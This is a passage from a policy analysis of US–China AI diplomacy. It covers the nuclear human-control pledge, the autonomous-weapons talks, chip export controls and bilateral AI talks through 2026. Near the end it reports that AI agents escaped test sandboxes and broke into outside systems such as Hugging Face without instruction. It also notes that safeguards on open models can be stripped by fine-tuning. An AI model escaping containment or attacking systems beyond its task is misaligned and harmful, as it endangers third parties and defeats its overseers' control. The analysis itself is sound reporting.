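Sullivan blamed the delay on Chinese suspicion of American proposals for reducing risk, and on Russia. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China could not accept it without openly disagreeing with its partner. Another explanation, from Lawfare's article written after the failure at Woodside, is that the United States was offering China nothing new in exchange, because it had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Negotiators also tend to value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary, a bias that psychologists call reactive devaluation.

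The Lima sentence is narrower than US policy, which since 2022 has required a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The two presidents mentioned only the decision itself. Their wording would therefore allow an AI system to detect what looks like an attack, recommend a response and transmit the order, as long as a person made the decision. The presidents also did not define human control, say which systems they meant or arrange for anyone to verify compliance.

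Sullivan made modest claims for the 2024 nuclear statement. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. He wanted a basic principle the two countries could build on. Asked whether Trump would honor it, he said he had no assurances.

The Trump administration has kept the American policy. It repeated the 2022 wording in a May 2026 report for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. But it opposed turning the idea into a UN text. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by Mexico, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control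 and communications systems. The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, but China did not.

Despite that vote, the four governments may still want humans to decide whether to launch missiles. Britain and France had made the same promise as the United States in 2022. The resolution covers whole communications systems as well as the final decision, and it calls for the elimination of nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers seldom vote for. Still, the United States was unwilling to support the principle in a resolution written by other countries, though it had stated it both alone and with China.

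### How academics and campaigners started the UN talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Simple versions, such as warship guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, have existed for decades. The current debate is mostly about weapons that could hunt for people or vehicles over a wide area.

Academics raised the subject of autonomous weapons before governments did. In 2009 a roboticist, a physicist and two philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a ban in November 2012, and a coalition of organizations started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. That May, Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, urged states to halt development of these weapons until they had agreed on rules.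 By November 2013 governments had agreed to hold talks, which began in Geneva in May 2014. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter supporting a ban.

This is better evidence of expert influence than the cases from Google, Brussels and the Pentagon, because within about a year of the Harvard report the campaigners got rival powers to discuss a subject that no government had put on the agenda. But they persuaded governments only to talk, and the governments chose a forum in which any one of them could block a result.

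That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The United States, China and Russia all belong to it, and its members decide by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed 11 nonbinding guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

Talks that require consensus can still produce a binding rule. In 1995 the same forum adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Both China and the United States later joined it. Militaries gave up little, because they could keep lasers for range-finding and for disabling equipment. Autonomy is far more useful to them than blinding lasers, because a drone that doesn't need a radio link to its operator can keep working when an enemy jams the signal.

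### China's partial ban and American opposition

In April 2018 China told the CCW's expert group that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Under such a rule, a country could design, test and stockpile the weapons, and be ready to use them within days of deciding to break the ban. Its rivals would then have a strong reason to do the same.

A ban on use alone still has some value. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and governments did not agree on the much stricter Chemical Weapons Convention until the 1990s. The laser protocol also bans use and transfer but not production. A ban on development would be especially hard to enforce for autonomous weapons, because a drone may need only a software update to attack without an operator's approval.

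China's definition is the bigger problem. Breaking Defense reported that Beijing counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off after launch. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would leave out the great majority of systems that militaries, including China's, are likely to build. Beijing can therefore say it supports a binding treaty while giving up almost nothing.

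The United States has been more open in its opposition. It argues that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and that better targeting could spare civilians. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each target.

In 2023 the United States and China took unexpected positions on a UN resolution that expressed concern about autonomous weapons. The United States was among the 164 countries that voted for it, China abstained, and Russia and four others voted against it. A campaigner told Breaking Defense that China abstained partly because of disagreement over definitions. In 2025 another resolution asked the CCW to finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations. It passed its committee by 156 votes to five, as Stop Killer Robots reported in *156 states support UNGA resolution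 on autonomous weapons*.

American policy had hardened by then, and during the same UN session the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected to global governance of AI, as the White House science adviser had at the Security Council that September.

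### The review conference of November 2026

The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments in 2023 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, was the last realistic chance to start formal negotiations before that deadline.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Løvold plainly wants a treaty, but the successive drafts support the account. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia had already blocked the agenda on the first day, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations.

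The text grew weaker with each draft:

- By Thursday evening it contained "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon diplomats proposed a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed sure what that was.
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, but it no longer promised a treaty.
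- By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Governments accepted that version. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 before states decide whether to make it binding. It also reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia thought existing law was enough. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one.

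The Swiss chair called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The chair was right to a small extent, because the group's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument and it may now write the instrument. But the group still works by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a binding text in 2028 as they did this year.

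Løvold and JURIST both name the United States and Russia as the main obstacles, and neither accuses China. That may be weak evidence of China's intentions. Where one objection can block a proposal, a government that dislikes it can keep quiet and let others take the blame. China would have to show its position if a binding text with a broad definition of autonomous weapons came close to adoption.

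Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends. Campaigners did this with antipersonnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions a decade later, and each time they got a strong treaty within about two years. Neither the United States nor China has joined either treaty. Supporters could complete a treaty on autonomous weapons the same way before 2030. It might stigmatize the weapons even in countries that stayed out, but it would not be an agreement between the United States and China.

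### The military AI summits

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). No government can veto the final text, because one that dislikes it can decline to endorse it.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call to use military AI responsibly | Endorsed | Endorsed |
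| Seoul, September 2024 | A "Blueprint for Action" that includes human control over nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Principles on responsibility, testing and oversight | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text was the vaguest of the three and the only one that both the United States and China accepted. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the Seoul blueprint called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted human control only over the decision to use them. China may therefore have objected in Seoul to the breadth of the clause, or to a text written largely by American allies, rather than to the principle of human control.

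The United States had also found that other governments disliked the clause. At the Hague summit it proposed its own political declaration on military AI, which promised human control over nuclear weapons, but it removed that promise before the final version came out in November 2023. Lawfare quotes an American official as saying the clause might have become "a stumbling block" for states that would otherwise endorse the declaration. China has not endorsed the declaration even without the clause.

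At the A Coruña summit, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. A summit without a veto can produce a more specific document than the CCW can, but the countries that matter most can ignore it.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, while diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over the word "negotiate". The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. He called this very important. No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

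*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, shows Bessent describing the agreement inconsistently. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. In the same answer he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement. "Any" decision would include a drone's choice of a single target, while "major" operations might include only the order to start a campaign, which no military leaves to software. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

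If Bessent's broader version is accurate, the presidents went well beyond the Lima statement by extending human involvement from nuclear weapons to all military force. But both governments published the same sentence at Lima, while the account of Shenzhen rests only on the recollection of Bessent, who as Treasury secretary is not in charge of weapons policy. Counting this as a shared political commitment would be a mistake until Beijing confirms the content in its own words.

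The American position in Geneva that week also makes the broad version hard to believe. If Washington had accepted human involvement in every military decision, it could have supported negotiations on a rule requiring it. It may have considered a promise between two presidents harmless but worried about a binding text open to 128 countries. Or Trump may have agreed to something much looser than Bessent described.

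### Why "human involvement" is hard to define and check

People can take part in an attack at very different points, and the phrase does not say which of them count.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Does it meet a promise of "human involvement"? |
|---|---|---|
| Software suggests targets, and an officer examines each before ordering a strike | Decides | Yes |
| Software chooses a target and gives an officer a few seconds to approve it | Approves, perhaps without real thought | On paper |
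| A weapon attacks unless an operator stops it | Can intervene | Disputed |
| An operator launches a drone that finds its own target an hour later | Starts the mission only | Yes, if a human need only be involved at launch |

The second arrangement already exists. Israeli officers told journalists in 2024 that during the war in Gaza they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target that an AI system had suggested. The Israeli military disputed this account. If the officers are right, a human was involved in every strike but did little more than approve it.

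*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes "meaningful human control" one of its five principles for using AI in nuclear forces. Whether control is meaningful depends on what the person in charge knows. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. An AI system that combined many sources into one confident assessment might give an officer less reason to doubt a false alarm.

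The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many experts who worry about AI in nuclear command also think it could be stabilizing if it improved early warning. A rule against all AI in nuclear forces would give up that benefit, and neither military would accept it. Negotiators would instead have to specify which tasks AI may perform and how much time and independent information a person must have, none of which the Lima sentence addresses.

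Checking compliance would be harder still. Inspectors can count missiles, but as Sullivan pointed out, they can't count algorithms in the same way or easily discern everything an algorithm can do. Whether an operator's approval is necessary depends on software and procedures that both militaries keep secret and could change soon after an inspection. No government will show a rival how it decides to launch nuclear weapons, so for now each would have to trust the other's assurances.

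### Useful norm or free promise?

Sceptics argue that the two powers agree on human control because it requires neither to change anything. The United States was already committed to it, and by Sullivan's own account nobody was about to do what the Lima statement rules out. Neither government has announced any change to its forces as a result. Wilson (2024), in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear*, welcomed the statement but warned that it was not binding and that a formal agreement might never follow, and none has in the two years since.

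The length of the negotiations counts against this view. If the sentence had required no concession from China, China could have accepted it at Woodside in 2023. Instead it held out for a year, and by agreeing it split from Russia on a nuclear question for the first time in this field. Sullivan values the statement mainly as proof that the two countries can manage a risk together while competing. That is a fair claim about diplomacy, but it does not show that the statement makes an accidental nuclear war less likely.

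A norm of this kind could matter most later, when it becomes harder to keep. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the pressure that is likely to build. A government that fears falling behind, or losing its ability to retaliate, may automate more of its nuclear forces or adopt a policy of launching as soon as it is warned of an attack. An official in either capital who opposed such a step could cite the president's public promise. This benefit is real but modest, and it depends on the promise being clear enough for people to tell when it has been broken. The Lima sentence just about meets that standard, since handing the launch decision itself to a machine would clearly violate it. Bessent's version is too vague, because almost any military operation has a human involved somewhere.

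The two governments have agreed only to restrict capabilities that neither wanted, which suggests a limit to such agreements. Werbach observes that AI systems able to find software flaws or disrupt an enemy's AI are dangerous in hostile hands but useful to any military, so neither country is likely to give them up. The same is true of autonomous drones.

The United States and China could make more ambitious promises that would still not require inspectors. China could adopt the American wording on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which would extend the Lima statement to warning systems and the transmission of orders. The two governments could also publish what they said to each other in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

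## Chip export controls and the idea of an AI race

On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department again restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips. China's Foreign Ministry called the new rule coercion and said it ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The chip controls are the strongest evidence that the two countries' interests in AI conflict. They have cost American companies billions of dollars in sales and limited the computing power that Chinese developers can buy, while most of the AI declarations the two governments have signed require little of either government.

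### What the controls restrict

Training a frontier model can take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers spread the work over tens of thousands of specialized chips, which must calculate quickly, have fast memory and exchange data quickly with one another. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that only a few companies can make such chips. The high-bandwidth memory they need is also scarce. A developer can use a larger number of weaker chips instead, but this takes more electricity and engineering.

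The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 to restrict China's ability to buy such chips and to make them. Under the rules, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The main limit is 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 5,000, which is above the limit.

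At first the rules covered a chip only if it also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links, and sold it to China legally. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, and Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 5,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, and again from that July |
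| H200 | 15,800 | Prohibited until Trump's announcement of December 2025, then possible with a license |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Prohibited |

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the list. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs said that round aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. Chinese officials who believe that Washington wants to slow their country down are reading American policy correctly.

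### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In its last days, the Biden administration extended chip export licensing to most of the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a system in which most countries needed advance vetting or a license to import large numbers of advanced chips. The rule was partly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centers. The Trump administration never enforced it and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

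Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. Three months later it let exports resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the much faster H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government.

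This time China held up the sales. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September. Some evidently got through, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products to China in its third quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters reported at the end of 2025, that would be fewer than 90,000 chips, compared with the roughly 750,000 the licenses allowed.

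BIS (2026) confirmed in May that exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. But Chinese companies could still rent computing time on chips bought by a company elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way, on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that the shift abroad began with the H20 restrictions of April 2025.

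The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) gives the main provisions:

- Exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless a US company operates the data center.
- Foreign data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, or they may lose access to American chips.
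- Systems for online retail and social media are exempt.

Overseas data centers that serve customers in China must also identify who is using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

A scandal probably influenced the rule's timing more than diplomacy did. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the law, and Nvidia has since reinstated Huang. The scandal also exposed a split in the administration. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule that Commerce was issuing. Trump told reporters that one view was "to be friendly with China" and the other was to have a "blowup", and that both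 were acceptable. A Chinese negotiator would struggle to tell what concession, if any, could change such a policy.

### China's countermeasures and demands

China has responded by restricting exports of raw materials whose supply it controls. In 2023 it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, the day after the new American controls on memory chips. In April 2025, during the tariff war, it required licenses for several rare earths used in magnets for cars, missiles and factory machinery. Some car plants outside China soon had to stop production. That October it claimed authority over foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended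 the October rules for a year.

China can use its rare earths to retaliate against American chip controls, so each country now holds something the other needs. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported no breakthrough on chips or rare earths at the talks in Shenzhen.

After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry asked Washington in general terms to return to "consultation and cooperation" and threatened countermeasures if it did not, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). An earlier request was more specific. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Chinese companies need that memory to build their own AI chips. Taken with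 the blocked H200s, this request suggests that Beijing cares more about ending its dependence on Nvidia than about buying more from it.

### Leverage or containment?

American supporters of the controls think they make an agreement safer. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A country with a long lead can slow down for safety without falling behind, and it has time to react if its rival breaks an agreement. A rival that is short of chips also has a reason to bargain.

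In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) advised Trump to preserve American leverage and to be skeptical of any AI guardrails that could not be verified or enforced. But Harding also advised the administration to reject any agreement that weakens the existing controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. If Washington will never relax the controls, Beijing cannot gain relief by accepting AI rules, so the controls are of little use in a negotiation, though they may still give the United States a lead.

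When the United States relaxed its chip export controls, it took a share of Nvidia's revenue from the H200 and asked for no commitment on AI safety. According to Stan, the US trade representative said after the May 2026 summit in Beijing that the leaders had not discussed chip controls. Nobody knows whether China would accept limits on frontier models in return for chips, because Washington does not appear to have made that offer.

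Chinese officials describe the controls as containment. Gabbott recalls that in June 2023 Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, demanded that the United States stop "suppressing" Chinese technology. The Foreign Ministry used almost the same language last month. On this view, an American proposal to limit training compute looks like an attempt to make a temporary advantage permanent. Beijing also has an interest in making this complaint because it may win concessions, but the stated aims of the controls make the suspicion reasonable.

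Some American analysts share part of this concern. In *America First Meets Safety First* (April 2025), Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, and Grace Werner accepted that the controls had slowed China down, but argued that they only delayed when it would have very powerful AI. They warned that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or even go to war. They recommended that the United States keep competing while reassuring China that it did not mean to destabilize the Chinese government.

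Chip export controls have not prevented the United States and China from making modest political commitments on AI, but there is no sign that they produced any. China signed the Bletchley Declaration about two weeks after the United States tightened the controls in October 2023. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, two years into the dispute, and Washington restricted memory chips about two weeks later. Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen after the latest rule. The controls would matter much more in talks on a treaty to limit AI training, because the two countries would then have to negotiate over computing power.

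Any leverage from export controls may not last. Harding quotes an estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of computing power. Counted from September 2026, that period ends between late 2028 and late 2029. If the estimate is right, an American government that wants to trade chips for safety rules would have to do so during the current presidential term or soon after it.

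### Who says there is a race?

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who was lead author on the 2020 Cambridge–Beijing paper, doubted that the United States and China were the main competitors in AI. "If there is a race," he told Gabbott in 2023, "it's between U.S. tech companies." He thought many technologists exaggerated Chinese competition to justify releasing products quickly and with fewer safety checks.

Gabbott's examples show who benefits from the idea of an AI race. Eric Schmidt headed a national commission on AI and security and warned of Chinese competition, while his venture capital firm invested in companies that won federal contracts. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that some privacy requirements for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2022 an executive of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the "global race" to argue against privacy guidelines.

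These people had a financial interest in what they said, but that doesn't make it false. People also use the idea of a race to support opposite policies. Members of Congress cite it when they call for tighter controls, whereas Huang argued that selling chips to China was good strategy for the United States. Nvidia was a main source of that argument in Washington, according to Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official quoted by AsiaOne.

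ÓhÉigeartaigh's description fits the companies better than the governments. In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each currently faces a greater competitive threat from the other two than from any Chinese developer. But officials in both capitals treat AI as a national contest. The Trump administration says so openly, and China's 2017 plan was competitive however it is translated. Restraint by American companies might not reassure China either. According to Stan, Beijing called it fearmongering when the industry proposed a slowdown this year.

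### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models are still months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. Harding judged in September that the United States was "well ahead" in both hardware and software. AI improves so quickly that a lead of months can fit that description.

The gap between American and Chinese models is hard to measure. American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so comparisons of public models make the gap look smaller than it is. Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers of American ones, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in 2025. This helps much more with catching up than with taking the lead.

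It is also hard to say how much of the gap the chip controls explain. Brundage and Werner thought the controls had pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently, citing DeepSeek's R1 model as an example. They added that ten times as much computing power brings much less than ten times the performance, so a large advantage in chips may produce only a modest advantage in models. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. And if Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on rented Nvidia chips, the present gap shows how Chinese companies perform under controls they could get around. The November rule will be the first real test of stricter controls.

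A lead of several months gives the United States little time to negotiate. Even the Montreal Protocol talks, which were quick, took about nine months. By the time the two governments agreed on a rule for today's strongest American models, Chinese developers would probably have models that were about as capable.

### Could a rule for two dozen laboratories work?

In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, August 2026), Charlie Andrade argues that AI rules could succeed where trade pressure on China has failed. Andrade is an undergraduate at the University of Kansas, and the essay was a runner-up in a student contest. It draws on William Norris, a scholar of economic statecraft, who holds that economic pressure works only if the government applying it needs the trade less than its target does, the target cannot buy the same thing elsewhere, and the government's demand is small enough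 for the target to accept.

Andrade found that American pressure on China met none of these conditions. American chipmakers depended heavily on Chinese customers, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earths. Companies also rerouted trade. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points, but total US imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. The United States was also in effect asking China to accept lasting American dominance in advanced technology, which no Chinese government would do.

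Andrade thought AI was still manageable because only about two dozen organizations in the two countries work at the frontier, most of them with close ties to the state. Governments can summon the heads of twenty laboratories, whereas tariffs had to reach some 50,000 exporters. Both countries would also suffer from an AI disaster, so a safety rule need not require either to surrender. Andrade proposed a channel for reporting incidents, shared methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, and tests before release to make sure that models could not improve themselves without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on their own. Andrade argued that a rule would be binding if the countries negotiated it now, but might not be in five years.

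A regulator can inspect twenty companies far more easily than 50,000, but a rule that covers every producer can still fail if regulators lose track of the product after the first sale. Even fewer companies design and make the most advanced chips, and Chinese developers still got access to them by renting them from data centers abroad. One of Andrade's tests is also out of date, because American models broke into outside computers this summer. It is too late for a rule to prevent that ability, but one could still require developers to contain it.

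Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case for the argument. Andrade calls their spread the most worrying trend. Two dozen laboratories may train the leading models, but once one of them publishes its model's weights, thousands of people can run the model privately, and neither government can recall it. Users can also remove many safeguards with a little extra training, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A test before release would therefore have to measure what a model could do after someone had removed its safeguards.

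A rule against releasing dangerous weights would also restrict Chinese companies more than American ones. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models and use them to win customers abroad, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Beijing would probably see such a rule as another restriction on its industry. But it has some reason to consider one, given that *Qiushi* described the harm from flawed open models in November.

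The number of capable developers will also grow as training takes less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about an eighth as many in two years, and with less than a hundredth as many in five. A rule with a fixed compute threshold would miss models as dangerous as those it was written for, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and cover more and more developers.

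Governments have less time to act than Andrade suggests. They may have five years before there are too many laboratories to manage, but open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier. A rule on releasing models with a particular dangerous ability therefore has to be in force within about a year of that ability first appearing in a closed model.

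## The official US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held a meeting devoted to AI in May 2024. Their next announced meeting on AI took place more than two years later, in September 2026. Within a week of that meeting, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

### Geneva, May 2024

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, they agreed that their officials would discuss the risks of advanced AI. The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. American officials told reporters beforehand that they expected no concrete results and would not negotiate over US technology policy.

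According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the United States sent technical experts to the talks who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The official summaries support this account. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology.

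Singer's contrast may be slightly overstated, because Yang's delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries. But the Foreign Ministry was in charge, and it had no reason to treat AI safety separately from the rest of the relationship. The United States wanted to discuss what models might do in a few years, while China objected to what Washington was already doing. Singer adds that the United States would not accept trading chips for safety commitments in 2024 and still should not. Without such a trade, China had little to gain from a second meeting.

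The Geneva talks produced no result that ranks on the scale of outcomes. In August 2024, when Jake Sullivan visited Beijing, the two governments said they would hold another round at a suitable time, but none took place before Biden left office. The only agreement on AI from that period was the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which the two presidents made six months after Geneva.

### Why the subject came back in 2026

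By the spring of 2026, frontier models had become a practical security problem. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to fix weaknesses in their systems and planned to do the same with smaller banks, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The risk to banks helps explain why the Treasury secretary became the main American negotiator on AI.

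A model that finds software flaws gives the two countries a common interest they lacked in Geneva. Much of the same software runs in both, so a criminal who uses an AI model to find a flaw can endanger banks in Shanghai as well as New York. Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar capabilities soon, at which point neither government could contain the danger by controlling its own companies. But the two countries' interests only partly align, because their intelligence services also want to know about unfixed flaws.

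OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents that summer in which AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Developers normally test an agent's hacking skills by giving it a practice target in a sandbox, a set of computers cut off from the outside world. If the isolation has a gap, the agent may find it and go on to attack real machines, although nobody told it to.

One victim of the attack by OpenAI's models was Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them to defend the company, so the team used an open model from China instead. Delangue concluded that open models make everyone safer. Hugging Face has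 a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the episode does show that safeguards can hinder defenders as well as attackers.

The incidents also gave diplomats an example of a cyberattack that no human had ordered. A government that finds an intruder in an important network will usually assume that someone chose the target. If the traces lead to a company in the rival country, officials may suspect that the rival government was responsible and may retaliate before they learn otherwise.

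Interest in extreme risks had also grown on the Chinese side. Singer points to Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute that had developed its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's. One institute's tests are weak evidence of what the Communist Party's leaders think, but China's delegation to a meeting could now include people who had measured the same dangers as the Americans.

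### An agreement to talk in Beijing

Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the trip as the first visit by a US president since 2017. The two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials have used repeatedly since.

The American and Chinese governments' accounts of the AI discussion were hard to reconcile. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. He did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". If he meant this literally, he was describing American standards that other countries would adopt, which no Chinese government would accept. He may have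 been speaking mainly to Americans who thought any talks with China were a concession.

Beijing described a more equal arrangement. On May 19, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In that report, Guo spoke of promoting AI as well as governing it, and gave no date or agenda. Stan, writing before the September summit, said in the headline that the earlier talks had "produced nothing".

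Guo and Stan could both be right, because an agreement to hold talks is a result only if the talks happen, and these did not happen until four months later. The Beijing result was the weakest kind of political commitment, because it covered only procedure and set no rules for AI.

### Bessent and He in New York

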